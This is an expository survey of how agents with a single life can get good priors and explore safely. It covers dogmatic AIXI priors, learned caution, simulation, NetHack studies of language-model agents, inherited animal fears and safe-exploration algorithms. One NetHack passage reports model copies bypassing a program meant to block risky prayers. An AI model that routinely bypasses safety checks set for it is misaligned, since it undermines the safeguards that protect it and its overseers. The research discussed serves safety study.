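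For an agent that only predicts, the choice of programming language matters little, because a fixed translator turns programs in one language into programs in another. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if program lengths in two languages never differ by more than $c$ bits, the resulting probabilities differ by at most a factor of $4^c$. This factor can be large, but it doesn't grow with the number of predictions.

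Leike and Hutter proved that nothing similar holds for an agent that acts. They showed how to build a universal prior, called the dogmatic prior, that makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy. Leike later gave an easier-to-follow version of the proof.

The proof starts with any computable policy $\pi$, even a pointless one such as turning in circles. For each environment $\nu$, we define a punishing twin that behaves exactly like $\nu$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. The twin is computable because $\nu$ and $\pi$ are.

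Next, we pick a small number $\varepsilon$, say 0.01. We move 99 per cent of each environment's probability to its twin and leave 1 per cent where it was. Every computable environment still has a positive probability, so the new prior is still universal.

While the agent follows $\pi$, it can learn from its observations which of the many environments its world resembles. But each environment and its twin predict exactly the same observations, so the odds between punishment and no punishment stay at 99 to 1, even after a million steps.

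Finally, compare the agent's options. If it departs from $\pi$, it expects a reward of 0 with a probability of 99 per cent and at most 1 otherwise, so departing is worth at most 0.01. If it stays with $\pi$, the punishment never comes, and the agent gets whatever $\pi$ normally earns. After any history $h$ in which the agent has followed $\pi$, we therefore have

$$\text{value of staying} = V^\pi_\xi(h), \qquad \text{value of departing} \le \varepsilon,$$

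where $\xi$ is the mixture under the original prior. As long as $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, following $\pi$ is the only optimal action. If turning in circles earns 0.02 per step, the agent will turn in circles for the rest of its life, even if it could earn 1 per step by walking away.

The agent abandons its policy only if it expects the policy to earn almost nothing, since it then has little to lose. An outsider would find it hard to force this. Withholding rewards would work only if it kept the agent's expectations below 0.01, and an occasional accidental reward might be enough to keep them above that. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would make this even harder.

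The agent can stay locked in even if it learns well. Leike points out that its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. Its remaining errors are about actions it never takes, but they can severely hurt its performance. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and $\pi$ gets every third bit right, the agent will be right a third of the time, while someone tossing a coin would be right half the time. With a row of slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on any machine that pays anything at all. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI may never converge to optimal behaviour.

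The programming language behind a dogmatic prior need not be very strange. Leike and Hutter calculate that, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, programs written for the ordinary machine need at most seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. This difference has little effect on a predictor, since it adds at most seven to the standard limit on the number of errors made when predicting a deterministic sequence, but it can determine what an acting agent does for the rest of its life.

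A prior can also fail by giving the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, Leike and Hutter construct a language in which every program begins with an $m$-bit key that scrambles the agent's actions. With two actions, for instance, a 1 in the key swaps them at that step. All keys are equally likely, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. Every policy is therefore optimal under this prior, including one that steps off a cliff.

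### Too much fear and too much confidence

The dogmatic prior makes an agent too fearful, but the same method can make one too confident. Leike and Hutter describe a universal prior that puts 99.9 per cent of its probability on an environment where one first action leads to Heaven and the other to Hell. An agent with this prior takes the action that it expects to lead to Heaven. If Heaven and Hell are actually swapped, the agent is in Hell after one step, even though its prior gave the swapped environment a positive probability.

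An agent can't correct a wrong prior about which actions are fatal through its own experience. If it wrongly believes that a safe action is fatal, it avoids the action and never sees evidence that it is safe. If it wrongly believes that a fatal action is safe, it takes the action and gets the evidence too late to use it.

One error can lose the agent far more reward than another. In the earlier door example, the safe actions give a reward of 0.9, Heaven gives 1 and Hell gives 0. An agent that wrongly believes the door leads to Hell loses 0.1 per step, and one that wrongly believes it leads to Heaven loses 0.9. If the safe actions gave only 0.1, the first agent would lose 0.9 and the second 0.1. It therefore makes sense to err towards caution when the safe actions already give a high reward, but less so when they don't.

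The fearful agent's one clear advantage is that it usually survives, so someone else can correct it. But its survival isn't certain, because it fears changing its policy, not danger itself. Suppose its policy earns 1 per step with a 1 per cent risk of death at each step, and the agent knows this. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent values this policy at about 0.5, far more than the 0.01 it expects from doing anything else. It therefore keeps following the policy, and half of such agents die within 69 steps, even if a perfectly safe alternative was available from the beginning.

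### Is there a right prior?

It is not obvious that there is a correct prior for a designer to adopt in response to these results. If a company sends robots to many planets, "correct" has a clear meaning, because somebody could in principle count the planets where A is fatal. For an agent whose environment is the whole universe, there is only one case, so there is nothing to count.

A designer can't identify the best prior just by asking how much probability each one gives to the actual world, though some people conclude that this is all that makes a prior good. The best prior by that standard is certainty about the truth, and nobody can select it without already knowing the truth. A designer could instead compare several priors by how well they fit the data so far, but that comparison needs a prior over priors. It also can't separate a punishing twin from its original, since both fit the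 data equally well.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural programming language. He considered how likely each universal machine is to simulate each other one, given the lengths of the translators between them, and looked for a stable distribution over machines. Leike and Hutter report that no such distribution exists. They also consider allowing only languages with a short translator to and from some reference language, but then the choice of reference language raises the same problem.

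Averaging over all languages instead of choosing one doesn't remove the dogmatic priors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if a predictor's average includes every universal machine, the possible priors are the same as without averaging. It also notes that if some languages are better than others, the method of selecting them can't allow arbitrary weights.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone could agree on one simple reference machine and state their other assumptions separately. The choice of machine would then matter little for the paper's results. This works well for theorists comparing results about prediction, but it doesn't protect an agent with a single life, because the prior everyone agrees on might get it killed.

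A more modest proposal is that a particular person may have a right prior, even if no prior is right for everyone. On this view, designers can aim for an agent that acts optimally by their own considered beliefs, though they cannot hope to build one that survives every possible trap. It is hard to see what else they could reasonably want, given what they know. One difficulty is that choices alone do not reveal someone's beliefs. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the probability of each world by the value of what happens there, so halving a world's probability and doubling its value leaves the agent's choices unchanged. A designer who watched a person refuse a gamble could not tell whether that person thought disaster likely or merely very bad.

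The dispute matters less for survival than it may seem. In the example with A and B, every prior that gives A a better than even chance of being safe leads to the same choice. A designer needs a prior without large errors about the fatal actions the agent will face, rather than the one correct prior. Many people suspect that an ordinary programming language with nothing peculiar added would avoid the dogmatic prior. They may well be right, but nobody has proved it.

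### Can learning repair a bad prior?

Another proposal is to accept an imperfect prior and give the agent a protected learning phase, during which an operator makes it try actions it would never choose. This works well against the simplest dogmatic prior. The punishing twins predict a reward of 0 forever after any departure from the policy, so if the operator forces one departure and the agent then receives a positive reward, it can rule out all of the twins.

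But it is easy to construct a prior that the learning phase doesn't correct. Suppose the twins penalize only departures made after that phase. They then predict everything during the phase correctly, and the odds are still 99 to 1 when the operator hands over control. Excessive confidence can also go uncorrected. An agent might give a high probability to a world just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun, and no operator can test this during training.

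Critics therefore argue that a learning phase is either unnecessary or not enough. An agent with a good prior will explore sensibly without being forced, and a bad prior may contain errors that no safe training can correct. The phase would be most useful for priors that start out bad but reliably become good after a certain amount of forced experience, and its defenders would have to say which priors these are. They can also argue that no real computer can work out all the consequences of a prior immediately. Even an agent given a perfect prior would at first act on a distorted version of it and would need time to improve.

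A related suggestion is to keep the prior and make the agent explore at some minimum rate. Supporters say that this is in theory another way of changing the prior, and that it may be easier to find a rate that works for most priors than to find a prior that makes the agent explore the right amount. Leike and Hutter agree that more exploration reduces the problem, since agents such as BayesExp, which seeks out information, eventually overcome the bias of any universal prior. But they add that BayesExp has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

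The claim that the two changes are equivalent is also doubtful. A prior can make an agent explore more after one observation and less after another, which a single exploration rate cannot do. An agent that explores randomly at a fixed rate will eventually run an experiment that could destroy the universe, whether it assigns destruction a probability of one half or one in a billion.

The most optimistic reply, made in an earlier section, is that real traps usually leave clues elsewhere, and that a trap without clues would need an extra law of nature for one action. If that law takes twenty bits to describe, the hypothesis that contains it starts out about a million times less likely than its rival without it.

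This is a good argument against unreasonable fears if the prior is already reasonable, because the twenty-bit penalty depends on the programming language. In the language behind the dogmatic prior, the world with the extra law is 99 times as likely as the world without it. The argument is therefore a reason not to choose such a language, but it doesn't help an agent that already has one.

A second objection is that some false hypotheses may give no sign of being wrong until it is too late. A universal prior contains every program, including some fairly short ones designed to predict accurately until a critical moment and then mislead the agent into an irreversible action. Until that moment, the agent's observations fit such a program as well as they fit the correct one. If the misleading program is ten bits longer, the agent favours the correct one by about a thousand to one, whether it has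 observed the world for a day or a century, and the odds are reversed if the misleading program is ten bits shorter.

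## Where can a good prior come from?

An agent with one life cannot find out for itself which actions are fatal, so its prior has to contain knowledge from elsewhere. Usually someone or something else made the mistakes first. Possible sources include a designer's rules, earlier tasks, simulated lives, recorded data, human writing and natural selection.

### Rules written in advance

The most direct method is for a designer to tell the agent which actions are dangerous. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how language-model agents carry out tasks, assigns each of the agent's actions to a reversibility class. Some actions, such as looking something up, leave the world unchanged. Others are irreversible, meaning that their effects can't be compensated for or that doing so would take too many resources. The designer knows these classes before the agent starts work, so the agent can avoid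 an irreversible action without ever having seen one go wrong. Acquiring this knowledge takes the designer effort, and it often comes from accidents that happened to other people.

Such rules cover only the situations the designer thought of. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, argue that nobody can list every hazardous situation in a realistic application. They give the example of a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. Snow makes the road more dangerous and also changes its appearance, so a rule written for ordinary roads may fail just when the risk is higher.

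### Dangers that earlier tasks had in common

An agent that has done several jobs in the same place can learn which actions were bad in all of them. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for an agent that already knows how to do a few tasks well. For each action in each state, the method measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. It then picks out the actions that are very bad on average and about equally bad in every task. For example, it would pick out walking into a wall, which is always wrong, but not turning left, which may be right for some destinations.

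From these actions, the algorithm learns a prior that gives every action a value. When the agent explores during a new task and proposes an action with a below-average value, the algorithm vetoes it with probability $\rho$ and chooses a better one at random. Suppose a state has $|A|$ actions, of which $U$ are unsafe, and the prior recognises an unsafe action with probability $C$. Karimpanal and colleagues calculate that the probability of an unsafe exploratory action is then the probability under purely random exploration multiplied by

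$$1-\frac{\rho\,(|A|\,C-U)}{|A|-U}.$$

With four actions, one of them unsafe, random exploration picks the unsafe one 25 per cent of the time. At $\rho = 0.95$, the value in most of the experiments, a perfect prior reduces this to 1.25 per cent, and a prior that recognises only nine unsafe actions in ten reduces it to 4.4 per cent.

The researchers tested the method in three simulated environments: a maze, an island surrounded by water, and an open area with twelve hazards. The agent first learned three or four tasks in each, then a new one. In all three, the prior reduced the number of collisions or steps into the water. In the open area, however, a rival algorithm was much safer, although it learned the task poorly. Its designers had told it explicitly what counted as a violation, so in this case, where someone could write a rule, the rule protected the agent better than the learned prior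 did.

The prior's usefulness also depends on the new environment being similar to the old one. Karimpanal and colleagues changed the maze in four ways and used the old prior as a starting point for learning a new one. The old prior helped in the three mazes where they added or removed walls. In the fourth, they moved most of the walls two squares up and two to the right, and starting with the old prior was slightly worse than starting without one.

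The agent learned this by hitting walls in its earlier tasks, where a collision lost it one point and left it where it was. Karimpanal and colleagues also deliberately leave the veto incomplete. They keep $\rho$ slightly below 1 so that the agent can still try every action in every state, which it must do for its learning to converge. If the unsafe action in the four-action example were fatal, half of all agents with a perfect prior would die within about 55 exploratory actions. An agent with a single life would need $\rho = 1$ and would have to give up the guarantee of convergence.

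### Simulated lives

In a simulator, the agent can die repeatedly with no loss except computing time. The designer chooses a distribution of simulated worlds and trains the agent to maximize its average reward per life across those worlds. Perfect training would produce the Bayes-optimal policy for that distribution. The distribution therefore acts as the agent's prior, and it is correct only if it contains each kind of danger in the right proportion.

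Finding rare dangers in simulation takes many simulated lives. If one world in a thousand contains a particular trap, the designer must run about 3,000 lives to have a 95 per cent chance that it appears at least once. If the simulator leaves the trap out, running more lives will not reveal it.

The training can also go wrong by teaching the agent never to explore. Norman and Clune's *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2024) describes this problem in agents that train on many environments and then have several episodes to adapt to a new one. Early in training, such an agent can't yet use what it discovers, so exploring only loses it reward. The training therefore discourages exploration, and without exploring, the agent never learns to use discoveries.

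The First-Explore method trains two separate policies. One is trained to get the highest reward in the current episode, while the other explores and is trained only to improve how well the first policy does afterwards. In a new environment, the agent explores for a fixed number of episodes and then uses the first policy for the rest.

One test uses a dark grid where the agent can't see the rewards until it reaches them. Each reward is drawn at random from between −4 and 2, so only a third are positive and the average is −1. Exploring is worthwhile only if the agent later returns to the good locations several times. Over ten episodes, First-Explore earned an average of 2.0, while the best of three earlier methods earned 0.2. Two of the three had learned to barely move. In a more complex maze, First-Explore earned 0.47 and the best earlier method earned 0.07. Perfect play would have earned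 at most 0.64.

These agents learned to accept an early loss for a later gain, but only losses they could make up in later episodes. The exploring policy ignores its own reward, so a penalty for dangerous actions has almost no effect on it. Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trying a new recipe in this way could endanger people or damage the kitchen. They suggest, but did not test, adding a safety penalty to the exploring policy's training, which might even give the agent a strong prior against dangerous actions.

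### Recorded data and a single attempt

A designer without a good simulator may have records of earlier experience. Chen and colleagues, who defined single-life reinforcement learning, tested the use of such records in 2022 on four simulated tasks. For each task, the agent had records of the last 50,000 steps of its training in a familiar version, and then had one attempt of up to 200,000 steps in a version with something new.

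With their method, QWALE (Q-weighted adversarial learning), the agent keeps learning during the attempt. QWALE trains a classifier to distinguish recorded states from those the agent is now visiting, giving more weight to recorded states from which the agent expected to do well. The agent then receives extra reward for reaching states that the classifier labels as recorded. If wind blows the agent off course, this reward encourages it to return to familiar states, especially those closest to the goal.

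The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten. The two comparison methods continued ordinary training, one of them with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

| Task | What was new | Ordinary training | With exploration bonus | QWALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug across a table | Starting position | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Steer a point to a target | Strong wind | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Run as a two-legged "cheetah" | Hurdles | 5 | 3 | 10 |
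| Close a microwave and a cabinet | Both open at once | 6 | 4 | 8 |

QWALE succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts and ordinary training in 19, though with only ten attempts per cell, smaller differences could be due to chance. The exploration bonus didn't help overall, because the agents' main difficulty was getting back from unfamiliar states, and the bonus rewarded them for staying there.

A failure in these tests means that the agent ran out of time, usually because it was stuck. Chen and colleagues excluded traps, and they modified the cheetah so that it could get up after landing on its back. QWALE brings an agent back after it has left familiar states, which is too late if leaving was the fatal mistake. Much of the later work on learning without resets also can't help after an irreversible mistake. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) groups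 single-life learning with methods for acquiring a skill in one continuous run, and notes that many of these teach the robot to undo its own task so that it can try again.

### Learning to be cautious

An agent facing a fatal risk has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar before it acts. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to do this without being told which actions were safe. They trained their agent on pictures of handwritten digits. Ten of its actions each named a digit and earned a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. An eleventh action always earned 0.25. The researchers then showed the agent pictures of clothes and letters, for which it had never received a reward.

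An agent that chose the action with the highest predicted reward took the eleventh action for less than 2 per cent of the clothes. It had learned to name digits, and it continued to do so when shown clothes such as boots.

The cautious agent uses many neural networks trained on the same digits from different random starting points. This training makes their predictions similar for digits, but their predictions for a boot can differ. In the most cautious version, the algorithm repeatedly draws 20 networks, finds the one that predicts the lowest reward for the current policy, and adjusts the policy to raise that prediction. One network may predict a reward of 1 for calling the boot a 3, but another will probably predict 0. All of them predict about 0.25 for the eleventh action, so the agent takes that action.

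When the algorithm planned for one picture at a time, this agent took the eleventh action for 89 per cent of the clothes and 68 per cent of the letters. Most of the letters for which it didn't look like digits, such as *o* and *s*. When the algorithm planned for all the pictures together, the rate fell to 29 per cent for clothes and to between 3 and 6 per cent for letters. It then searched for the network that was worst on average over the whole set, and a network that is pessimistic about one boot may be optimistic about the next. The single-picture version is the relevant one for a fatal risk, because the agent has to survive each choice and not just do well on average.

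The networks also needed enough training data to become cautious. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1 per cent of the digits, the more pessimistic versions were no more cautious than the others, because the networks hadn't yet learned that the eleventh action was reliable. With 10 per cent of the digits, the more pessimistic versions were again more cautious.

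In a final test, the agent drove a simulated car. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and hitting one reduced the reward. When obstacles then appeared on the road, the more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the others mostly kept to full speed. Some of the networks had generalised from collisions beside the road to collisions on it, which was enough to slow an agent that planned for the worst. The agent's caution therefore depended on earlier crashes, none of which was fatal.

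The method handles uncertainty about rewards, but it assumes that the agent knows where each action leads, which an agent in the Heaven or Hell problem does not know. It also relies on disagreement between the networks to make the agent cautious. If they all drew the same wrong conclusion from the data, the agent would not be cautious.

### Language models and permanent death

A language model's prior comes from text, which includes many accounts of fatal mistakes. NetHack, an old computer game about exploring a dungeon, is a convenient test of how useful such a prior is, because a character's death is permanent and ends the game. It is also very hard to win. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), people often take years to win for the first time, even with outside guides.

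*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models played NetHack in their first life and after several deaths. Each agent played five games in a row from the same random seed. One version kept a complete, searchable log of its earlier lives, and the other had only the notes it chose to write. The score estimates the chance that a human player who had got equally far would win. All the agents played poorly in their first life, although the models probably knew the game's conventions. After five lives, GPT-5.6's average best score was 24.5 per cent with the log and 13.5 per cent without it. For Kimi K3, the figures were 11.3 and 5.1 per cent.

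The gap between the two versions is good evidence that a detailed record of past deaths is useful, because both had the same other advantages. The best of five games is usually better than a single game, even for a player who learns nothing, and with the same seed an agent may have met parts of the same dungeon again. Single games also vary a great deal. GPT-5.6 reached 25.7 per cent in its best first life with the log, more than GPT-6 Astra's 20.6 per cent in the best previously published game.

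*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, October 2026) studied knowledge that passes from one copy of a model to the next. Every copy started with a guide written by experts and played one game. After each round of ten games, the model reviewed the games and revised the notes and programs that later copies inherited. Each round used new games, so no copy could rely on a remembered map. The table shows average in-game scores.

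| Model | First three rounds | Last five of 41 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,019 | 5,831 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 improved reliably. The other models inherited the lessons of about 400 games and gained little or nothing from them. (In-game score is an imperfect measure, since, as *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out, it doesn't always match progress towards winning.)

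An agent's death can turn into a rule for later copies. In NetHack, prayer heals a character who is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently, but is otherwise risky. An early copy of Claude Opus 5.5 had written a program that blocked risky prayers. With 3 of its 18 hit points left, the copy bypassed the program, prayed and died with a score of 576. The model then added a rule that later copies should pray only through the program. Nine rounds later, a copy waited until the program allowed a prayer, recovered fully and scored 25,822. Some later copies still bypassed the program and died while praying.

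GPT-5.5 had a similar problem in chess. It kept adding rules against a particular capture to its notes and programs, but its list of prepared opening moves took effect before any of the checks, and it was still making the mistake in the last round.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested whether models notice an irreversible action that looks harmless. The agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something, but whatever it has read stays true. If it reads the wrong record, it can no longer change the fact it needs to change. A designer who had marked all reading as reversible would have missed this danger, as most of the models did. In tests published in November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-4o-mini read the wrong record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes, while DeepSeek Flash rarely did.

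The two Claude models and GPT-6 Luna played optimally when reading locked nothing, so they understood the rest of the task. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of their mistakes, and the same reminder on every record prevented most of them. They could evidently work out the danger, but didn't do so reliably without a reminder when they were choosing. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar gap in simple grid worlds, where models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. An agent with one life therefore needs a prior that contains the right warning, and it has to consult that prior before every step that might be fatal.

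### Inherited fear

Natural selection was producing priors about fatal dangers long before anyone designed an agent. Suppose half the mice in a population fear the smell of foxes and half do not. In each generation, foxes kill 10 per cent of the fearless mice before they breed, while the fearful ones all escape but have 1 per cent fewer young because they spend less time feeding. The odds that a mouse is fearful then grow by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, each generation and pass 100 to 1 after 49 generations. This is the same arithmetic as Bayesian updating, with breeding success in place of the probability of an observation. Nearly all the mice now inherit a fear of foxes, which spread because foxes killed fearless mice in earlier generations.

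If the foxes then disappear, the odds fall by only 1 per cent per generation and take 69 generations to halve. A fear that does little harm can therefore last long after the danger has gone. *Large-scale forward genetics screening identifies Trpa1 as a chemosensor* notes that laboratory rodents still fear cats and snakes after generations without predators. One of its requirements for calling a behaviour innate is that an animal raised in isolation shows it on first meeting the stimulus.

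Animals often inherit a response to a cue rather than knowledge of the predator. Rosen, Asok and Chakraborty (2015), in *The smell of fear*, review experiments in which a single chemical from fox droppings made mice and rats freeze, although they had never met a fox. Captive-bred monkeys that have never seen a snake fear both real and toy snakes, according to *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex*. These responses are still somewhat selective. In *Parents know best*, the hearts of damselfish embryos sped up more at the smell of an unfamiliar predator than at that of an unfamiliar plant-eater, so the embryos weren't just reacting to something new. They may have recognised a chemical that many fish-eaters produce when they digest their prey.

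*A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* suggests why these fears start out broad. An animal that knows nothing is safer being wary of every long, slithering creature than of only one venomous species, and it can narrow the fear as it learns. But false alarms waste time and energy, as *The effect of turbidity on recognition and generalization of predators and non-predators* points out, so selection doesn't favour unlimited fear.

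Not all of this knowledge is present at birth. *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* describes infant macaques that let go of their mothers and approached snakes without fear until their mothers grabbed them. The evidence for primates is less clear than for rodents. The same review puts the first alarm calls of white-faced capuchin monkeys at about eleven months of age, whereas *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?* cites calls at live snakes from infants one month old. The second review concludes that researchers need more evidence to settle whether primates evolved to detect snakes, and allows for both innate and learned fear.

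An inherited prior fits the world the ancestors lived in, and it can fail when that world changes. *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship* discusses prey that have no evolutionary history with a predator, often because people introduced the predator. Such prey may not recognise the threat, and more of them get eaten.

The cane toad, a poisonous species introduced to Australia, poses the same problem for predators, because eating one can be fatal. In *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey*, crocodiles in areas without toads took toad and chicken baits equally often, while those in areas with toads generally avoided the toad. This aversion developed in less than eight years. That is very fast for an inherited change in such a long-lived animal, so some crocodiles may have learned from a meal they survived, or those most willing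 to eat toads may have died.

A general wariness of new food gives animals some protection even from a danger their population has never met. *Choose your meals carefully* reports that about 40 per cent of monitor lizards from toad-free areas refused a toad's leg, although they readily ate something harmless. Where toads had arrived, the lizards' willingness to eat them soon fell to a minimal level and had stayed there for at least 80 years.

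Animals can also make the opposite error and avoid harmless prey. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* (Caller and Brown, 2013) found that rainbow fish from waters with cane toads were reluctant to attack the toads' tadpoles from the start, but they also attacked fewer of the harmless native tadpoles. This caution lowers their risk of poisoning but loses them some food, so it benefits them only if toad tadpoles are common enough.

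People can sometimes teach animals a fear they lack without any of them having to die. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, often die from eating cane toads. *The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications* describes baits that taste like toad but don't kill them, and quolls that have eaten these baits are less likely to attack real toads.

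## How can an agent explore safely on its own?

Even with a good prior, a robot may know that one small area is safe but not where the nearest cliff begins. Several methods let an agent learn more about its environment without a mentor. The agent takes only exploratory actions that it can already show to be safe enough, then uses what it learns to show that other actions are also safe enough.

### Keeping a way home

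Moldovan and Abbeel took their rule from careful human learners. Beginners with a model helicopter lift it just off the ground and set it down again a few times before going higher. Skiers avoid slopes into valleys with no lift back up. Because both only go where they can get back from, they don't need a list of everything that could go wrong.

Under the rule, an agent may follow an exploration policy $\pi_o$ only if it could return home with at least a chosen probability $\delta$ whenever somebody recalled it. Such a policy is $\delta$-safe. Formally, there must be a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

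$$E_{\beta}\,E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

Here $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent reaches its home state $s_0$ and 0 otherwise. The agent sets out from $s_0$ under $\pi_o$, the recall comes at a random time $T$, and the agent starts back from its state at that time, $S_T$. The outermost expectation averages over the agent's beliefs $\beta$ about the true transition probabilities $P$, so the whole expression is the agent's own estimate of its chance of getting home.

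If the agent knows that its world is ergodic, every policy passes. In most other worlds no policy passes at $\delta = 1$, because some unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the machine. The designer therefore has to choose an acceptable risk.

### Safety belongs to policies

Safety can depend on how often an agent does something, so the simpler approach of labelling each state or action as safe or unsafe and forbidding the unsafe ones doesn't work. Suppose a rope bridge holds with a probability of 99 per cent at each crossing. An agent that crosses once and comes back has a 98 per cent chance of getting home, but an agent that crosses a hundred times has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving. No single label for the bridge could be right for both agents. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small example in which two policies share a state and an action, yet one meets a safety level of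 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap.

The formula also requires a single return policy for all the worlds the agent considers possible. For example, an agent may be in a valley with two exits, one leading home and the other into a crevasse, and be unable to tell which is which. It is certain that a way home exists, but its chance of taking it is only one half. This is the Heaven or Hell problem, which the agent now faces on its way back.

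A planner that used the average of its beliefs would make a different mistake. Suppose the slope out of a valley is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. The chance of getting home is one half, because if the first attempt fails, all the others will too. A planner that used only the average would give every attempt a fresh one-half chance of success, and would calculate that it could eventually get out by trying again.

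### A stricter rule that a computer can check

The exact rule is too hard to compute in general. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes at least one of the three alternatives in every clause true. They turn this into the problem of getting home. The way home has one stage for each clause and three routes through each stage, and a route is open only if its alternative is true. The agent considers all assignments equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when a satisfying assignment exists.

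They therefore replace the rule with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. The agent plans with the average transition probabilities $p$ after all, but pays a penalty for every step whose result it is unsure of:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}E_\beta\Big[\min\big(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

They prove that the penalised value is never higher than the true chance of getting home. In the valley with the uncertain slope, the penalty is −0.5 per attempt. If $v$ is the value of trying until the agent gets out, then $v=-0.5+0.5\times1+0.5v$, which gives $v=0$. The true chance is 1/2, so the plain average of 1 is too high, while the stricter rule underestimates the chance, which is the safer error. The stricter rule may also exclude some policies that are safe enough. Half the penalty would have been enough in their simulations, and in the valley it would give exactly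 1/2.

The agent then solves one planning problem to find the best return policy, and a second to find the best exploration policy among those that leave a good enough chance of return. Almost any method that rewards exploration with a bonus can supply the goal for the second problem.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested this in 2012 on a simulated rover in a Martian landscape of two square kilometres. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. Its prior came from height measurements made from orbit, and it could measure the surrounding terrain from a distance. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell in 15,000 steps, measured as a reduction in entropy.

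| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that required a 98 per cent chance of return, but calculated that chance from the plain average, did just as badly. Caution therefore helped exploration here, although the most cautious rover learned much less than the least cautious of the three safe ones.

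The 98 per cent applies only to each plan, not to the whole journey, because the rover plans again after every step and treats its current position as the new home. If every plan carried an independent 2 per cent risk, half of all rovers would be lost within 35 plans. The real risk was evidently far lower, but an agent with a single life needs one guarantee that covers all its plans together.

### Growing a safe set

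*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) offers such a guarantee. In its setting, every state has a safety value and is safe if that value is above a threshold. The agent can measure the value only by visiting the state, and the measurements are noisy. It knows where each of its moves leads, and it starts in a small set of states it knows to be safe.

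To judge states it hasn't visited, the agent assumes that nearby states have similar safety values. More precisely, this smoothness assumption is that the safety value is Lipschitz continuous, so it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The algorithm, SafeMDP, also uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each state a predicted safety value and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near states the agent has measured and grows with distance from them.

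Suppose a rover stands on square 0 in a row of squares one metre apart, the threshold is 0, and $L$ is 2 per metre. If measurements show that the value at square 0 is at least 5, the values at squares 1 and 2 must be at least 3 and 1. The safe set therefore expands to include both squares, but not square 3, where the value could be as low as −1.

The floor of a ditch one metre to the south also has a value of at least 3, but the rover could not climb out again, so it does not go in. Square 1 is safe, is one move away and has a safe way back, so it joins the set. The rover drives there and finds a value of at least 4, which proves that everything within two metres is safe, including square 3. Square 2 can join in the next round.

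SafeMDP visits the available state with the most uncertain value, choosing only from those where a good measurement could prove new states safe.

The expansion can stop before the set includes every safe state. Suppose the true values at squares 3 and 4 are 1.5 and 0.3. Both squares are safe, but even with a perfect measurement at square 3, the rover can conclude only that square 4 is above −0.5, so it never goes there. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, finds everything that this kind of reasoning can reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

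The proof requires wide margins of error. With a 5 per cent chance of failure over the whole run, the formula puts the lower bound after a hundred measurements more than 360 standard deviations below the prediction. An agent with such margins would hardly move, so the experiment used a fixed margin of about 1.4 standard deviations. Even if the statistical model is right, the true value of a state lies below that bound about 8 per cent of the time. The paper acknowledges that this margin is meant to provide safety in each round, not over all rounds together.

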